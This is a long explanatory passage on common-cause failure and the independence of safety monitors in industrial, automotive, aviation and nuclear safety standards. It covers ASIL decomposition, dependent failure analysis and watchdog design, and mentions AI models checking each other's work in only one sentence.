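# Common-Cause Failure and the Independence of Safety Monitors

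## Shared failures and why a safety monitor must be independent

The motor of a factory machine turns at the speed its controller commands. Where people have to reach close to the moving parts, engineers can add a safety monitor, a second device that measures the speed independently and cuts the motor's power if the speed passes a limit. The monitor is useful only if it still works when the controller fails. A common-cause failure, in which one event or root cause makes two or more elements fail, can disable the controller and the monitor together.

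The nuclear industry published its first guideline on modelling common-cause failures in 1975. Practically all functional safety standards now require designers to account for them, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The same problem has come up again where one AI model checks another's work.

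### The motor, its controller and its monitor

*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) describes how a drive with a frequency inverter works. A microprocessor in the controller generates a pattern of electrical pulses, which switch power transistors on and off. The transistors feed the motor a current that makes its magnetic field rotate. A monitor compares the measured speed with a limit and triggers "safe torque off" if the speed exceeds it. In this state, no power that could turn the motor reaches it. One way to do this is to cut the supply voltage to the optocouplers, the parts that carry the pulses from the microprocessor to the transistors. The transistors then receive no pulses, whatever the microprocessor generates.

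A stop command can also run through the controller's own microprocessor, which stops generating pulses when the signal at its "enable" input drops. Werner and colleagues rate this reliance on one chip as too weak for most machines and call for a second, independent channel, such as a contactor (a heavy-duty switch) in the mains supply. A channel is a set of parts that can carry out a safety function on its own. Using two channels for one stop is an example of redundancy, which means having more than the function strictly needs. A monitor is an element that watches another element and blocks, corrects or reports its unsafe behaviour.

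Suppose now that the controller and the monitor draw on the same 3.3-volt supply. An overvoltage on that supply can damage both at once. What happens to the motor depends on what breaks. Many faults in a drive of this kind are harmless to people: Werner and colleagues found that a short-circuited power transistor blows fuses or destroys further transistors, and the drive simply stops working. They also rule out that random interference could produce a usable pulse pattern, because the pattern is too complex. The faults they worry about sit in the signal and control inputs, where a wrong signal can set off the pulses when nobody has asked for them, so that the motor starts or speeds up. A healthy monitor would cut the power. A monitor that the same overvoltage has damaged may do nothing. (Plain loss of the supply would be a much milder event if the optocouplers depend on it too, since the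 motor would coast to a standstill. That is safe unless the motor was holding up a load.)

An error in a shared specification can do the same damage without anything breaking. No single speed limit is considered safe for all machines, so someone has to set one for each. Suppose the specification gives a limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute for setting-up work when it should be 150, and the designers of the controller and the monitor both follow it. If the motor then runs at 1,400 with an operator's hands nearby, the monitor doesn't intervene because the speed is within its limit. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from an engineering-software company, distinguishes performing a function as required from performing it as specified, and counts an incorrect specification as a possible source of failure. In this example, both devices fail because they don't perform as required, even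 though they perform as specified.

### Functional safety and the two kinds of fault

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* illustrates this with an example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which a thermal sensor in a motor's windings switches the motor off before it overheats. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it doesn't have to detect or respond to anything.

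The IEC's general standard for the field is IEC 61508, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted for road vehicles as ISO 26262. Both grade safety requirements by how much rigour they call for. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the most demanding). ISO 26262's vocabulary volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), sets out automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D (the most stringent). The level determines which of the standard's requirements a developer has to meet.

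Developers can save money by showing that elements are sufficiently independent. Under what ISO calls ASIL decomposition, they may then split one safety requirement into redundant requirements, assign these to different elements and lower the level of each. If the claim of independence is mistaken, the shared failure stays in the design, and the developer has also put less rigour into each part.

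Faults are either random or systematic, and redundancy affects the two kinds very differently. A random hardware failure, such as a worn-out capacitor or a cracked solder joint, occurs at an unpredictable time but follows a probability distribution, so engineers can predict its rate with reasonable accuracy. A systematic fault is introduced in specification, design, manufacture or procedure. It causes a failure every time the triggering conditions arise, and replacing the part with an identical one does not help. According to ISO, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures, documentation or similar factors removes the failure. The wrong speed limit is a systematic fault, and every machine built to that specification has it.

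### Common-cause and cascading failure

Dependent failures are either common-cause or cascading. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two elements fail, as when the overvoltage on the shared supply reached both the controller and the monitor. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. For example, if the controller and the monitor keep their data in the same memory, a bug in the controller's software could overwrite the speed limit that the monitor reads.

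Whether a failure is classed as cascading or common-cause depends on which elements are included in the system. If the power supply is counted as an element, its failure cascades into the controller and the monitor, but if only those two devices are counted, they have suffered a common-cause failure. ISO notes that the label can depend on the hierarchy of elements and on how they behave over time, and that a cascading failure may be the root cause of a common-cause one. Definitions also vary between fields. Rausand and Lundteigen report that after almost five decades of analysis no definition of common-cause failure has been generally accepted. The IEC 61508 definition, for instance, covers only events that disable two or more channels and bring the whole system down, whereas ISO's covers any two elements of the item under study, whether or not anything dangerous follows.

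Two failures with a common cause need not happen at the same moment. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a shock, which hits all the elements at once, from a rising stress such as heat, humidity or vibration, which wears them down over time. The slower kind is a particular problem for a monitor because, as Werner and colleagues point out, a fault in the path that shuts off the power shows only when the safety function has to act, unless something tests that path. For example, damp could ruin the monitor's output in March and the controller's input in June. During the three months between, the machine would run normally and appear protected.

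ISO's vocabulary distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the shared feature through which the cause reaches both elements. When an overvoltage on a shared supply makes two elements fail, the overvoltage is the root cause and the supply is the coupling factor. ISO's other examples are two programs that use the same memory, and two control units in one compartment of a car that floods. A designer can make the root cause rarer with a better voltage regulator, or remove that particular coupling with a second supply.

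### Independence and freedom from interference

ISO 26262 defines two kinds of separation between elements, freedom from interference and independence. Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Independence is stricter because it requires the absence of all dependent failures that could do so, including common-cause failures. A monitor can therefore be free from interference and still fail along with the controller from a common cause.

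The motor shows how this plays out:

| Event | Type | Freedom from interference | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller software overwrites the monitor's speed limit | Cascading | Lost | Lost |
| Overvoltage on the shared supply damages both | Common-cause | Kept | Lost |
| One wrong speed limit goes into both designs | Common-cause | Kept | Lost |
| Monitor trips for no reason and the drive loses power | Cascading | Kept | Kept |

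In the last row, one element's failure stops another from doing its job, but the motor comes to rest, which violates no safety requirement here. Both definitions count only failures that could violate one, so neither counts this failure. exida, a company that certifies automotive products against ISO 26262, likewise notes in its guide to the terms that elements with freedom from interference can still have cascading failures between them, as long as those failures are harmless.

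exida also warns of a trap in the 2011 edition. In one passage of that edition "interference" means only a cascading failure that runs from an element with a lower ASIL, or with none, up to an element with a higher one. Two elements at the same level could then never "interfere" with each other in that sense, and yet one could still bring the other down and so break freedom from interference. A supplier who reports "no interference" may have shown rather little.

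Engineers can often get freedom from interference by putting up barriers, such as separate memory for the monitor or hardware that stops the controller's software from writing where it should not. A barrier between the two devices does not protect against a cause that reaches each of them separately. To guard against such causes, somebody has to review everything the two devices share, including things that appear on no circuit diagram, such as the specification. Read literally, ISO's definition of independence is very hard to meet, because two devices on one machine always share something. This is presumably why the rule on ASIL decomposition requires "sufficient" independence.

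### When two failure probabilities may be multiplied

The usual case for redundancy rests on a multiplication. If the controller fails dangerously in one year out of 1,000, and the monitor is out of action in one year out of 1,000, then both fail in the same year once in a million years. The arithmetic is right only if the two failures are independent. The general rule, with C for a failure of the controller and M for a failure of the monitor, is

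P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M | C)

where P(M | C) is the probability that the monitor fails given that the controller has failed. One may put the plain P(M) in its place only when the controller's failure makes the monitor's neither more nor less likely. ISO builds its definition on this: failures are dependent when the probability of their joint occurrence differs from the product of the separate probabilities.

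A small calculation shows how much hangs on it. Let a damaging overvoltage on the shared supply have a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, and let each device also have a probability of 9 in 10,000 of failing for reasons of its own. Each device on its own still fails about once in 1,000 years, so its individual record looks the same as before. The probability that both fail is now

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001008

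or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than the product rule gives. Nearly all of it comes from the supply, although the supply accounts for only a tenth of each device's failures. (Engineers call that tenth the beta factor.)

Using better parts that halved each device's chance of failing independently would reduce the joint probability only from 1.008 to 1.002 in 10,000. Adding a third device on the same supply would not bring it below 1 in 10,000 either. Getting below that requires making the overvoltage rarer or no longer sharing the supply.

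One failure can in principle also make the other less likely, in which case multiplying their probabilities overestimates the chance that both occur. Rausand and Lundteigen class common-cause failure as positive dependence, so when there is a common cause, multiplying underestimates that chance, which is the more dangerous error. Software and specifications raise a further difficulty. ISO's definitions of dependent and independent failures cover software failures even when nobody calculates their probability, and in those cases the engineer must defend a claim of independence without probabilities to multiply.

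### Why a second copy does not remove a design fault

Duplicating a channel works well against random hardware faults because two parts of the same type seldom wear out in the same hour, provided they do not share a power supply or a source of heat. Werner and colleagues describe a drive with two speed sensors, two processors and two separate ways to shut off the power. The processors continually compare their safety-related data. If a sensor or processor fails, the two sets of data differ, and the working side can still stop the motor.

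The two-processor drive can miss a systematic fault in its software. In an example of a failure from exida, a program that calculates a vehicle's speed outputs an invalid value because it doesn't handle an overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for the space set aside for it. If both processors ran this program, a high enough speed would overflow both calculations. Both could then produce the same falsely low speed, and the comparison would detect no error. Two random faults would be very unlikely to match so exactly, but matching errors should be expected when both copies of a program contain the same fault.

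ISO has a separate term, common mode failure, for when several elements fail in the same manner. How similar the failures have to be depends on the check meant to catch them. If a system compares the outputs of two processors cycle by cycle, only identical errors go undetected. If it compares two temperature sensors and reacts to a difference of 5 °C or more, both readings can drift far from the true temperature without being detected, as long as they stay less than 5 °C apart.

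The obvious remedy is diversity, which means using different solutions to the same requirement, such as another processor, program or team. ISO notes that diversity can deal with certain types of common-cause failure but "does not guarantee independence". A second team that writes the monitor from scratch might well avoid the overflow, but if it works from the same specification, it will still program a limit of 1,500.

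### Independent people

The second half of ISO's definition of independence, "organizational separation of the parties performing an action", concerns people. It applies to confirmation measures, the standard's term for the reviews, audits and assessments that check whether the developers have achieved functional safety. An assessor is independent in this sense when they are organisationally separate from the people whose work they examine.

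Either kind of independence can exist without the other. An independent assessor may examine a controller and a monitor that share a supply. The assessor's independence may make an objection more likely, but it does not give the monitor its own supply. Conversely, a team that checks its own work can produce two well-separated channels. Showing that a monitor is independent therefore requires separate evidence from showing that it was independently assessed.

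Two channels can also fail together because the same people work on both. Rausand and Lundteigen's coupling factors include shared hardware, software, installation staff, maintenance staff and procedures. In one of their examples, two pressure sensors fail to detect high pressure because someone miscalibrated both. The motor's two speed sensors could fail in the same way if one technician set both with the same faulty instrument, even if their wiring were separate.

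## What the safety standards require

To get credit for an independent monitor, developers have to satisfy their industry's safety standard, and the standards differ in what they accept as proof of independence. Some call for physical separation or a second technology, some set a failure rate, and most leave much to reasoned argument. ISO 26262 relies mainly on argument. Its rules are in Part 9 of the 2018 edition, where clause 5 covers ASIL decomposition, clause 6 covers elements with different ASILs within a larger element, and clause 7 covers dependent failures.

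### ASIL decomposition

Safety requirements in ISO 26262 form a chain from a safety goal for the whole vehicle down to individual pieces of hardware and software. A requirement lower in the chain normally takes the highest ASIL of the requirements it came from. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls this rule ASIL inheritance. The exception is decomposition, which splits a requirement into new ones that can have lower ASILs, provided that each would satisfy the original by itself.

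The standard allows only certain splits. In some of them, both elements keep an ASIL. A developer may also leave the full level on one element and give the other only "QM" (quality management), which means that a company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
| --- | --- |
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
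| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original level, which distinguishes a B(D) element from one that only ever had to meet ASIL B. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two levels in every split add up to the original. This makes the table easier to remember, but the sum is not based on a probability calculation.

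To see a split at work, put the motor and its monitor into an electric car. Suppose the carmaker has rated the following requirement ASIL D: the motor must not drive the car unless the driver presses the accelerator. The developer splits it into B(D) plus B(D):

- The controller must generate no pulses unless its own pedal sensor shows that the driver has pressed the pedal.
- The monitor must cut the supply to the optocouplers if current flows in the motor while a second pedal sensor reads zero.

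Each requirement is sufficient on its own. If the controller's software wrongly commands torque, the monitor stops the motor. If the monitor has failed, a working controller still produces no torque that the driver hasn't requested. The developer may now build both elements with the methods for ASIL B. For software testing, for instance, Part 6 of the standard highly recommends branch coverage at ASIL B, in which the tests run every branch of the program. At ASIL D only, it highly recommends the much more laborious check that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

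In return, the developer must provide evidence that the elements are independent. Suppose a reviewer finds that both pedal sensors draw their reference voltage from one regulator, and that a drift in this voltage makes both sensors report a pressed pedal. The controller would then command torque and the monitor would not stop it. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL when the elements are not sufficiently independent. The developer would have to develop both the controller and the monitor to ASIL D, which costs more than building a single element to ASIL D. The sensors would still share the regulator, so the developer would also have to give each sensor its own reference or treat the regulator as an ASIL D part.

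Under Clause 5, duplicating a device or software is generally not enough to reduce the ASIL, because both copies contain the same systematic faults. To justify the reduction, a developer must show, through an analysis of dependent failures, that the copies are sufficiently independent or that their common causes of failure lead to a safe state.

When a safety requirement is split between a function and its monitor, the standard recommends giving the monitor the higher level. This makes the D(D) plus QM(D) option attractive, because a carmaker can develop a complex torque controller under ordinary quality management and apply the full rigour only to a small monitor. The monitor then has to meet the whole safety requirement by itself, and the controller must not be able to interfere with it.

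The method also assumes that a monitor can make a failed function safe by switching it off. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, ISO 26262's designers mainly had in mind functions that can be safely switched off when they fail. Cutting the torque of a car's motor is usually safe, but cutting the steering of a self-driving car at speed is not. A monitor that can only switch the steering off therefore does not satisfy the requirement by itself, and the developer would need a second channel that can steer.

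### What decomposition leaves unchanged

Decomposition deals with systematic faults and does not relax the targets for random hardware failure. For an ASIL D safety goal, the target is a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, and the controller and monitor in the example must still meet it together. According to ISO, confirmation measures (reviews, audits and assessments) also stay at the level of the safety goal, and the developer must integrate and test the two elements together at ASIL D.

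Engineers have not always kept to these limits. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in writing the standard, found in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that companies applied the method in different ways, some of which did not fit its intent. One likely source of confusion is IEC 61508, which does let developers claim a higher integrity level for redundant hardware. D'Ambrosio and Debouk also suggest two commercial reasons for what they call "modified" ASIL algebra. Carmakers have to divide a system among suppliers and specify requirements for each, and designers like to build systems from parts that already have an ASIL.

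Combining lower-rated parts to claim a higher rating reverses the decomposition rule. Two parts rated ASIL B on their data sheets do not make an ASIL D system, because they may do different jobs, and then neither can replace the other. When ISO revised its vocabulary in 2018, it added notes to the 2011 definition of decomposition to exclude random hardware failure and confirmation measures.

Developers can decompose requirements at any level, from the functional concept down to hardware and software. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (Mohan, Törngren and Behere, 2017) argues for doing it as early as possible, preferably in the functional safety concept, where engineers assign safety requirements to parts of the architecture. An early split gives suppliers clear targets, but nobody may yet know which voltage regulator or circuit board the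 two elements will share, so the developer has to check the claim of independence again once the design is settled.

### Coexistence and dependent failures

Clause 6 covers a different situation, where several functions share one element and only some of them matter for safety. A car's central computer might run braking software at ASIL D and a music player with no ASIL. The default is to develop everything in the element, including the music player, to the highest level present. The developer can avoid this by showing freedom from interference, for example that the music player cannot overwrite the braking software's memory or use up its processor time.

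Clause 6 sets a weaker condition than clause 5, which is reasonable for elements that don't back each other up. Nobody relies on the music player to stop the car when the braking software fails, so a power cut that disables both is no worse than one that disables the braking software alone. A monitor, however, must keep working when the element it monitors fails. If a developer runs a controller and its monitor on one processor and proves only that neither can corrupt the other, the proof meets clause 6 but not clause 5.

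Clause 7 sets out how the developer must back up such claims. The aim of dependent failure analysis, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* puts it, is to identify single events or causes that could bypass or invalidate a required independence or freedom from interference. The search has to cover faults from development, manufacture, installation and repair as well as random hardware failures, the environment, shared external resources and wear. For every plausible cause, the developer must specify a measure that deals with it. ISO gives a framework for finding such causes in an annex, but the annex is informative, which means that developers don't have to follow it. (The next section describes how they carry out the analysis.)

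ISO is preparing a third edition of the whole series. On 14 October 2026 it opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 5 (hardware) and sent the draft of Part 8 (supporting processes) to its members. Part 9 was further behind. In July 2026 ISO still listed it as a second working draft, on which comments had closed in March. The 2018 text therefore remains the one to follow.

### IEC 61508: separating protection from control

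IEC 61508 starts from the machine or plant and its control system. In the 2010 edition, the definition of common-cause failure covers only concurrent failures of separate channels that make the system fail, but the rules on independence also apply to the relation between the safety system and the ordinary controls.

A developer can either treat the control system as safety-related and build it to the standard, or treat it as not safety-related. In the second case, the control system must be separate and independent from the safety system, and nobody may claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). This limit keeps a company from using an optimistic estimate for the controls to justify weaker protection.

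The 2010 edition sets out conditions for counting several protective systems as independent of one another. The systems must work in functionally different ways and use diverse technologies. They must not share parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make them all fail dangerously, and they must not share operating, maintenance or test procedures. The last condition would cover the case of a technician who miscalibrates two speed sensors with one faulty instrument. A company that can't meet every condition can still carry out an analysis to show that the systems are "sufficiently independent", the same phrase ISO uses.

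IEC 61508 has a counterpart to ASIL decomposition, based on "systematic capability", a grade from 1 to 4 for how far one can trust an element to be free of dangerous systematic faults. If two sufficiently independent elements have the same grade, and the safety function fails only when both have a fault, the developer may rate the combination one grade higher. Adding more elements cannot raise the rating further. ISO 26262 does allow repeated decomposition, so a B(D) requirement may be split again into A(D) plus A(D).

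For random hardware failures, IEC 61508 requires the developer to estimate the rate at which the safety function fails. The estimate must include common-cause failures, which developers usually account for with a beta factor.

Under Part 3 of the standard, if software elements that share a computer have different SILs, the developer must treat all of them as having the highest one unless the design shows "adequate independence" in space and time. Independence in space means that one element must not change data that another uses. Independence in time means that it must not use so much processor time, or lock a shared resource for so long, that the other misses its deadlines. Developers typically use hardware memory protection and fixed time slots for each program. The word "independence" can mislead, because two programs separated in this way still stop together if the processor stops. ISO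 calls this kind of separation "freedom from interference".

### What changes in Edition 3

The techniques for separating software are in an informative annex, and they remain there in the draft of Part 3 that IEC (2025) sent out for voting. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an overview by the consultancy Gofore, reports that the new edition updates these techniques.

The bigger change is in Part 2, which covers hardware and complete systems. The draft from IEC (2025) contains a normative Annex E on common-cause failure analysis, which developers must follow to claim compliance. The annex covers the method, how such failures propagate, and the architecture, and includes an open-ended table of "common cause initiators". The 2010 edition already required developers to justify independence and include common causes in their calculations, but the detailed method was in an informative annex to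 Part 6. The Part 6 draft from IEC (2025) keeps guidance on common-cause failure in informative annexes, so the drafts strengthen the duty to analyse common causes without making the calculation guidance mandatory.

Annex letters may not match between editions. Annex E of the 2010 edition covers redundancy on a single chip, and that material moves to a new document, IEC 61508-2-1.

According to IEC, Edition 3 also adds requirements to Part 1 on levels of independence for the people who carry out assurance activities. The 2010 edition already grades the independence of assessors by SIL and requires a separate organisation at SIL 4.

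The final vote on Part 2 of Edition 3 closed on 13 November 2026. In mid-November the IEC catalogue still listed the edition as in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists Edition 2 as the published version and early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3. Until then, developers work to the 2010 text of Edition 2.

### Process plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors

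IEC 61511 applies the ideas of IEC 61508 to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. IEC (2026) issued the series as a new collected set in June 2026. The 2016 edition of Part 1 requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough from the safety system that it cannot compromise the safety system's integrity. This requirement does not apply if the company builds the control system to the standard too. The likelihood of common-cause and other dependent failures between layers of protection must be "sufficiently low", and in most cases the company may assess this with or without numbers.

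The standard is stricter about how much risk reduction a company may claim. If the ordinary control system also serves as a layer of protection, the company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from it, however reliable the system has been. This cap limits the harm if the company wrongly believes that its layers of protection are independent, and it doesn't require anyone to measure how dependent they are.

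Section 25.1309 of the US civil aviation rules for large aeroplanes requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. It also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, result in such a condition. The advisory material for the rule treats a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. It also rules out any common cause that could defeat both a part and the provisions for containing that part's failure. A controller and monitor that share one unprotected power supply would fail this test, however reliable the supply.

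ARP4761A, SAE International's guideline on assessing aircraft safety, splits the search for common causes into three analyses. One goes through the aircraft compartment by compartment, another considers outside events such as a bird strike or a bursting turbine, and the third looks for shared design and manufacturing errors in redundant parts. Its companion, ARP4754A, also allows a trade similar to ASIL decomposition, on a scale where A is the most demanding level. For a catastrophic condition, the developer may build two independent members to level B, or one to level A and the others to no lower than C. The developer must consider whether the functions came from different requirements and whether the items have different designs. The first check is meant to catch errors such as a wrong speed limit that goes into two separately written programs.

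Nuclear regulators have the strictest requirements for diversity. US rules require a reactor's protection system to be separate enough from its controls that a failure in a shared component leaves the protection intact. Since 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also expected applicants to assume that a software fault disables every redundant channel of the digital protection system at once. They then calculate, using realistic assumptions, whether the plant would cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If it would not, the plant needs a diverse means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. In 2023 the NRC expanded the policy to let applicants use risk estimates to justify measures other than diversity.

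The international standard for nuclear control systems is IEC 61513. Its third edition (IEC, 2026) aligned it with the design requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which a designer must provide diverse means if a computer-based system's necessary reliability cannot be demonstrated with high confidence. The first edition, from 2001, suggested that no one should claim a failure rate below about one in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, and that figure included common-cause failure of the system's redundant channels.

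| Field | Separation | Diversity | Number | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | As far as the claim of independence needs it | Not required, but identical copies rarely earn a lower ASIL | For random hardware failure | "Sufficient" independence |
| General (IEC 61508) | Controls apart from protection, unless built to the standard | For systems counted as independent, unless analysis justifies an exception | For random hardware failure, with common causes included | "Sufficient" independence |
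| Process plants (IEC 61511) | Controls apart from protection, unless built to the standard | One factor to consider | Credit for ordinary controls capped at 10 | "Sufficiently low" dependence |
| Civil aviation (25.1309) | Checked by compartment and outside event | Supports lower development levels | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic conditions | No single failure; the applicant must show independence |
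| US nuclear (NRC) | Protection apart from controls | Required where the plant could not otherwise cope | Optional risk estimates since 2023 | The plant copes with an assumed common failure |

### How independent is "sufficiently independent"?

Neither ISO 26262 nor IEC 61508 sets a measurable threshold for sufficient independence. The usual defence is that the most troublesome shared faults are systematic, and systematic faults are hard to quantify. In the introduction to the draft of IEC 61508 Part 2, the IEC accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It nevertheless allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the safety function has achieved its target failure rate. The claimed rate is partly a convention that stands for the amount of careful work experienced engineers believe is enough.

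Testing cannot easily replace the convention. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, one prototype running continuously would take about 11,400 years, on average, to fail. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year would log three times as many hours in a year, but only after the carmaker had sold them, and a software update could make much of that data irrelevant.

Critics of the phrase object that two competent assessors can examine the same shared voltage regulator and reach opposite conclusions, and that the standard doesn't settle which is right. The developer usually argues for "sufficient", the answer that saves it money. D'Ambrosio and Debouk's findings partly support the objection. They show that practice drifted from the intent of clause 5, but not how often a claim of independence turned out to be false.

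For random hardware failures, a standard could define "sufficiently independent" with a numerical threshold. Suppose that the controller and the monitor each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and that the pair must stay below 10⁻⁸. If 10% of each device's failures also affect the other, the shared failures alone reach that limit, so the threshold would have to be well under 10%. This calculation doesn't work for the wrong speed limit, because that fault is either in the specification or not, and if it is, both devices have it. A 10% threshold would look precise but wouldn't cover such faults, which are the ones redundancy handles worst.

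The defence of qualitative rules is therefore sound, but it doesn't justify everything the automotive rule allows. A rule can specify what happens when the evidence is thin without using a probability. In aviation, for example, failures that an applicant can't show to be independent count as one failure. The NRC avoids much of the dispute by assuming that independence has already failed and examining what protection is left. For the factory motor, this would mean assuming that the controller and the monitor have both failed, then checking whether a guard or a hand-operated switch still protects the person at the machine. This approach is expensive because it may require a whole additional system, with its own faults and false alarms. That is a fair reason to reserve it for the gravest hazards, and it helps explain why the NRC now accepts alternatives.

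## Analysing and testing the independence of a design

ISO 26262 sets no threshold for "sufficient" independence, so developers have to argue the case afresh for each design. They do this with the dependent failure analysis that clause 7 of Part 9 requires, in which engineers look for single causes that could defeat two elements at once. Schneider, Sorokos and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Dependent Failure Analysis*, warn that a dependency nobody has detected can invalidate crucial assumptions behind a safety argument. The work has six steps:

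1. Find every place where the argument relies on two elements not failing together.
2. List what those elements share.
3. Ask which events or errors could defeat both through something on the list.
4. Add measures that prevent the shared failure, or detect it in time to reach a safe state.
5. Verify that the measures work.
6. Record what remains shared, and why that is acceptable.

Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko describe much the same sequence for automotive chips in *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*. If the risk remaining at the end is too high, the engineers improve the measures and evaluate them again.

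### Finding where the argument relies on independence

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. For the electric car in the previous section, the top event is the motor driving the car when nobody is pressing the accelerator. This happens only if the controller wrongly commands torque and the monitor fails to cut the supply to the optocouplers, so an AND gate joins the two failures. Below each failure, OR gates join the causes that would each be enough to produce it, such as a software error or a faulty pedal sensor.

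An AND gate lowers the calculated risk only if its inputs seldom occur together, so the analyst starts by listing these gates. Let R be a drift in the voltage regulator that both pedal sensors use, C any other dangerous fault in the controller and M any other dangerous fault in the monitor. The top event is then

(C or R) and (M or R) = R or (C and M)

The drift alone is enough to cause it. The tree shows this only if the analyst traces both sensor faults back to the regulator's drift and gives that event the same name in both branches. An analyst who stops at "sensor 1 reads high" and "sensor 2 reads high" will multiply two small probabilities as if the faults were independent, even though the same drift causes both.

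Engineers call this method of working down from the top event deductive analysis. Chonnad and colleagues recommend combining it with inductive analysis, which starts from a known cause, such as a stuck clock, and follows its effects upwards. Deductive analysis focuses on dangerous outcomes and can begin as soon as there is a rough architecture. Inductive analysis needs more detail about the design, but it may reveal failures that nobody had considered.

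Some AND gates are easy to miss because one input is a self-test rather than a second channel. Chonnad and colleagues give the example of a single fault that affects both a chip's working logic and its error-detection mechanism. The argument relies on the logic and the mechanism not failing together as much as it relies on the controller and the monitor not doing so.

In a large plant, checking every pair of redundant parts would take too long. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear power plants, instead groups components that share a coupling factor. Models often treat all members of a group as alike, which can hide differences between them. For example, four processors might run the same software while only two of them sit in the same cabinet. Putting all four in one group and those two in a second group accounts for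 both the shared software and the shared cabinet.

### The seven groups of initiators

To help with the third step, ISO 26262-9:2018 sorts dependent failure initiators into seven groups. An initiator is a root cause that can make two elements fail through something they share. Julitz and Tordeux (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, list the groups in a discussion of redundancy for self-driving cars. The electric car can supply an example of each:

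| Group | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Shared resources | One regulator supplies the reference voltage for both pedal sensors, and it drifts |
| Shared information inputs | The controller and the monitor read the same motor-current signal, which has stuck at zero |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | Water gets into the housing and damages both circuit boards |
| Systematic coupling | One faulty compiler introduces an error into both programs |
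| Components of identical type | Both devices use the same model of current sensor, which misreads when hot |
| Communication | The controller sends the monitor an outdated value, and the monitor acts on it |
| Unintended interfaces | Electrical noise from the controller's wiring disturbs the monitor's |

The groups overlap, so an engineer could list the regulator under shared resources or, because its voltage affects the sensor readings, under shared information inputs. The choice doesn't matter much as long as someone records the regulator.

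Identical components, such as two sensors of the same type, can share a fault, but buying one of them from another manufacturer may prevent this. Systematic coupling is harder to remove because it can connect parts that look quite different. For example, a developer could run the controller and the monitor on different processors but have one team write both programs, with the same compiler and the same misunderstanding of how the pedal works.

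Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators* is a detailed working checklist for an open-source automotive software platform. Where a project needs diverse software because of ASIL decomposition, its engineers have to consider whether the two versions were written by the same people, in the same programming language or even in the same "social-cultural context". Under the checklist, a software library is a shared resource only if both the function and its safety mechanism use it. One column is meant to help engineers prioritise, but every entry in it is "Medium", so they still have to decide where to look first.

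A checklist works better with concrete scenarios. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, suggests asking what happens if the main power supply fails, a communication bus malfunctions or a shared sensor provides faulty data. It also extends the search for common causes to things that circuit diagrams don't show, namely the development process and its tools, including compilers and code generators.

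### The motor controller and a three-level monitor

Carmakers faced nearly the same problem with petrol and diesel engines once electronic accelerator pedals replaced mechanical cables. A German working group standardised a solution called the E-Gas (or EGAS) monitoring concept. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2022) describes the concept's three levels in a safety manual. Level 1 computes the functions the engine needs, such as torque. Level 2 checks Level 1's results against a selected set of parameters. Level 3 is an external element that checks whether the other two are working correctly. In the manual's example, Levels 1 and 2 run on different processing units of one chip, and Level 3 is a separate device.

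Suppose the developer of the electric car starts with only Levels 1 and 2, as two programs on one processor. The AND gate joins "Level 1 commands the wrong torque" with "Level 2 fails to stop it". The two programs share the processor, its memory, the clock, the power supply and the output that switches off the optocouplers. A damaged multiplier in the processor could make Level 1 calculate too much torque and Level 2 calculate too high a torque limit. The developer therefore adds Level 3, a small monitoring chip.

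This chip supervises the processor with a question-and-answer watchdog. It sends a question, for example a number from a stored list, and the processor must return the right answer within a set time. The processor works out the answer using the same kinds of instruction that Level 2 needs, so the damaged multiplier produces a wrong answer. The monitoring chip then cuts the optocouplers' supply itself. A watchdog that only waits for a regular pulse would not react to wrong calculations as long as the pulses kept coming.

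The monitoring chip also needs its own clock. Suppose the answer is due within 10 milliseconds and normally takes 8. If a fault halves the frequency of the processor's clock, the answer takes 16 milliseconds. A watchdog that counted the ticks of the same clock would also run at half speed, so it would measure 8 milliseconds and miss the fault.

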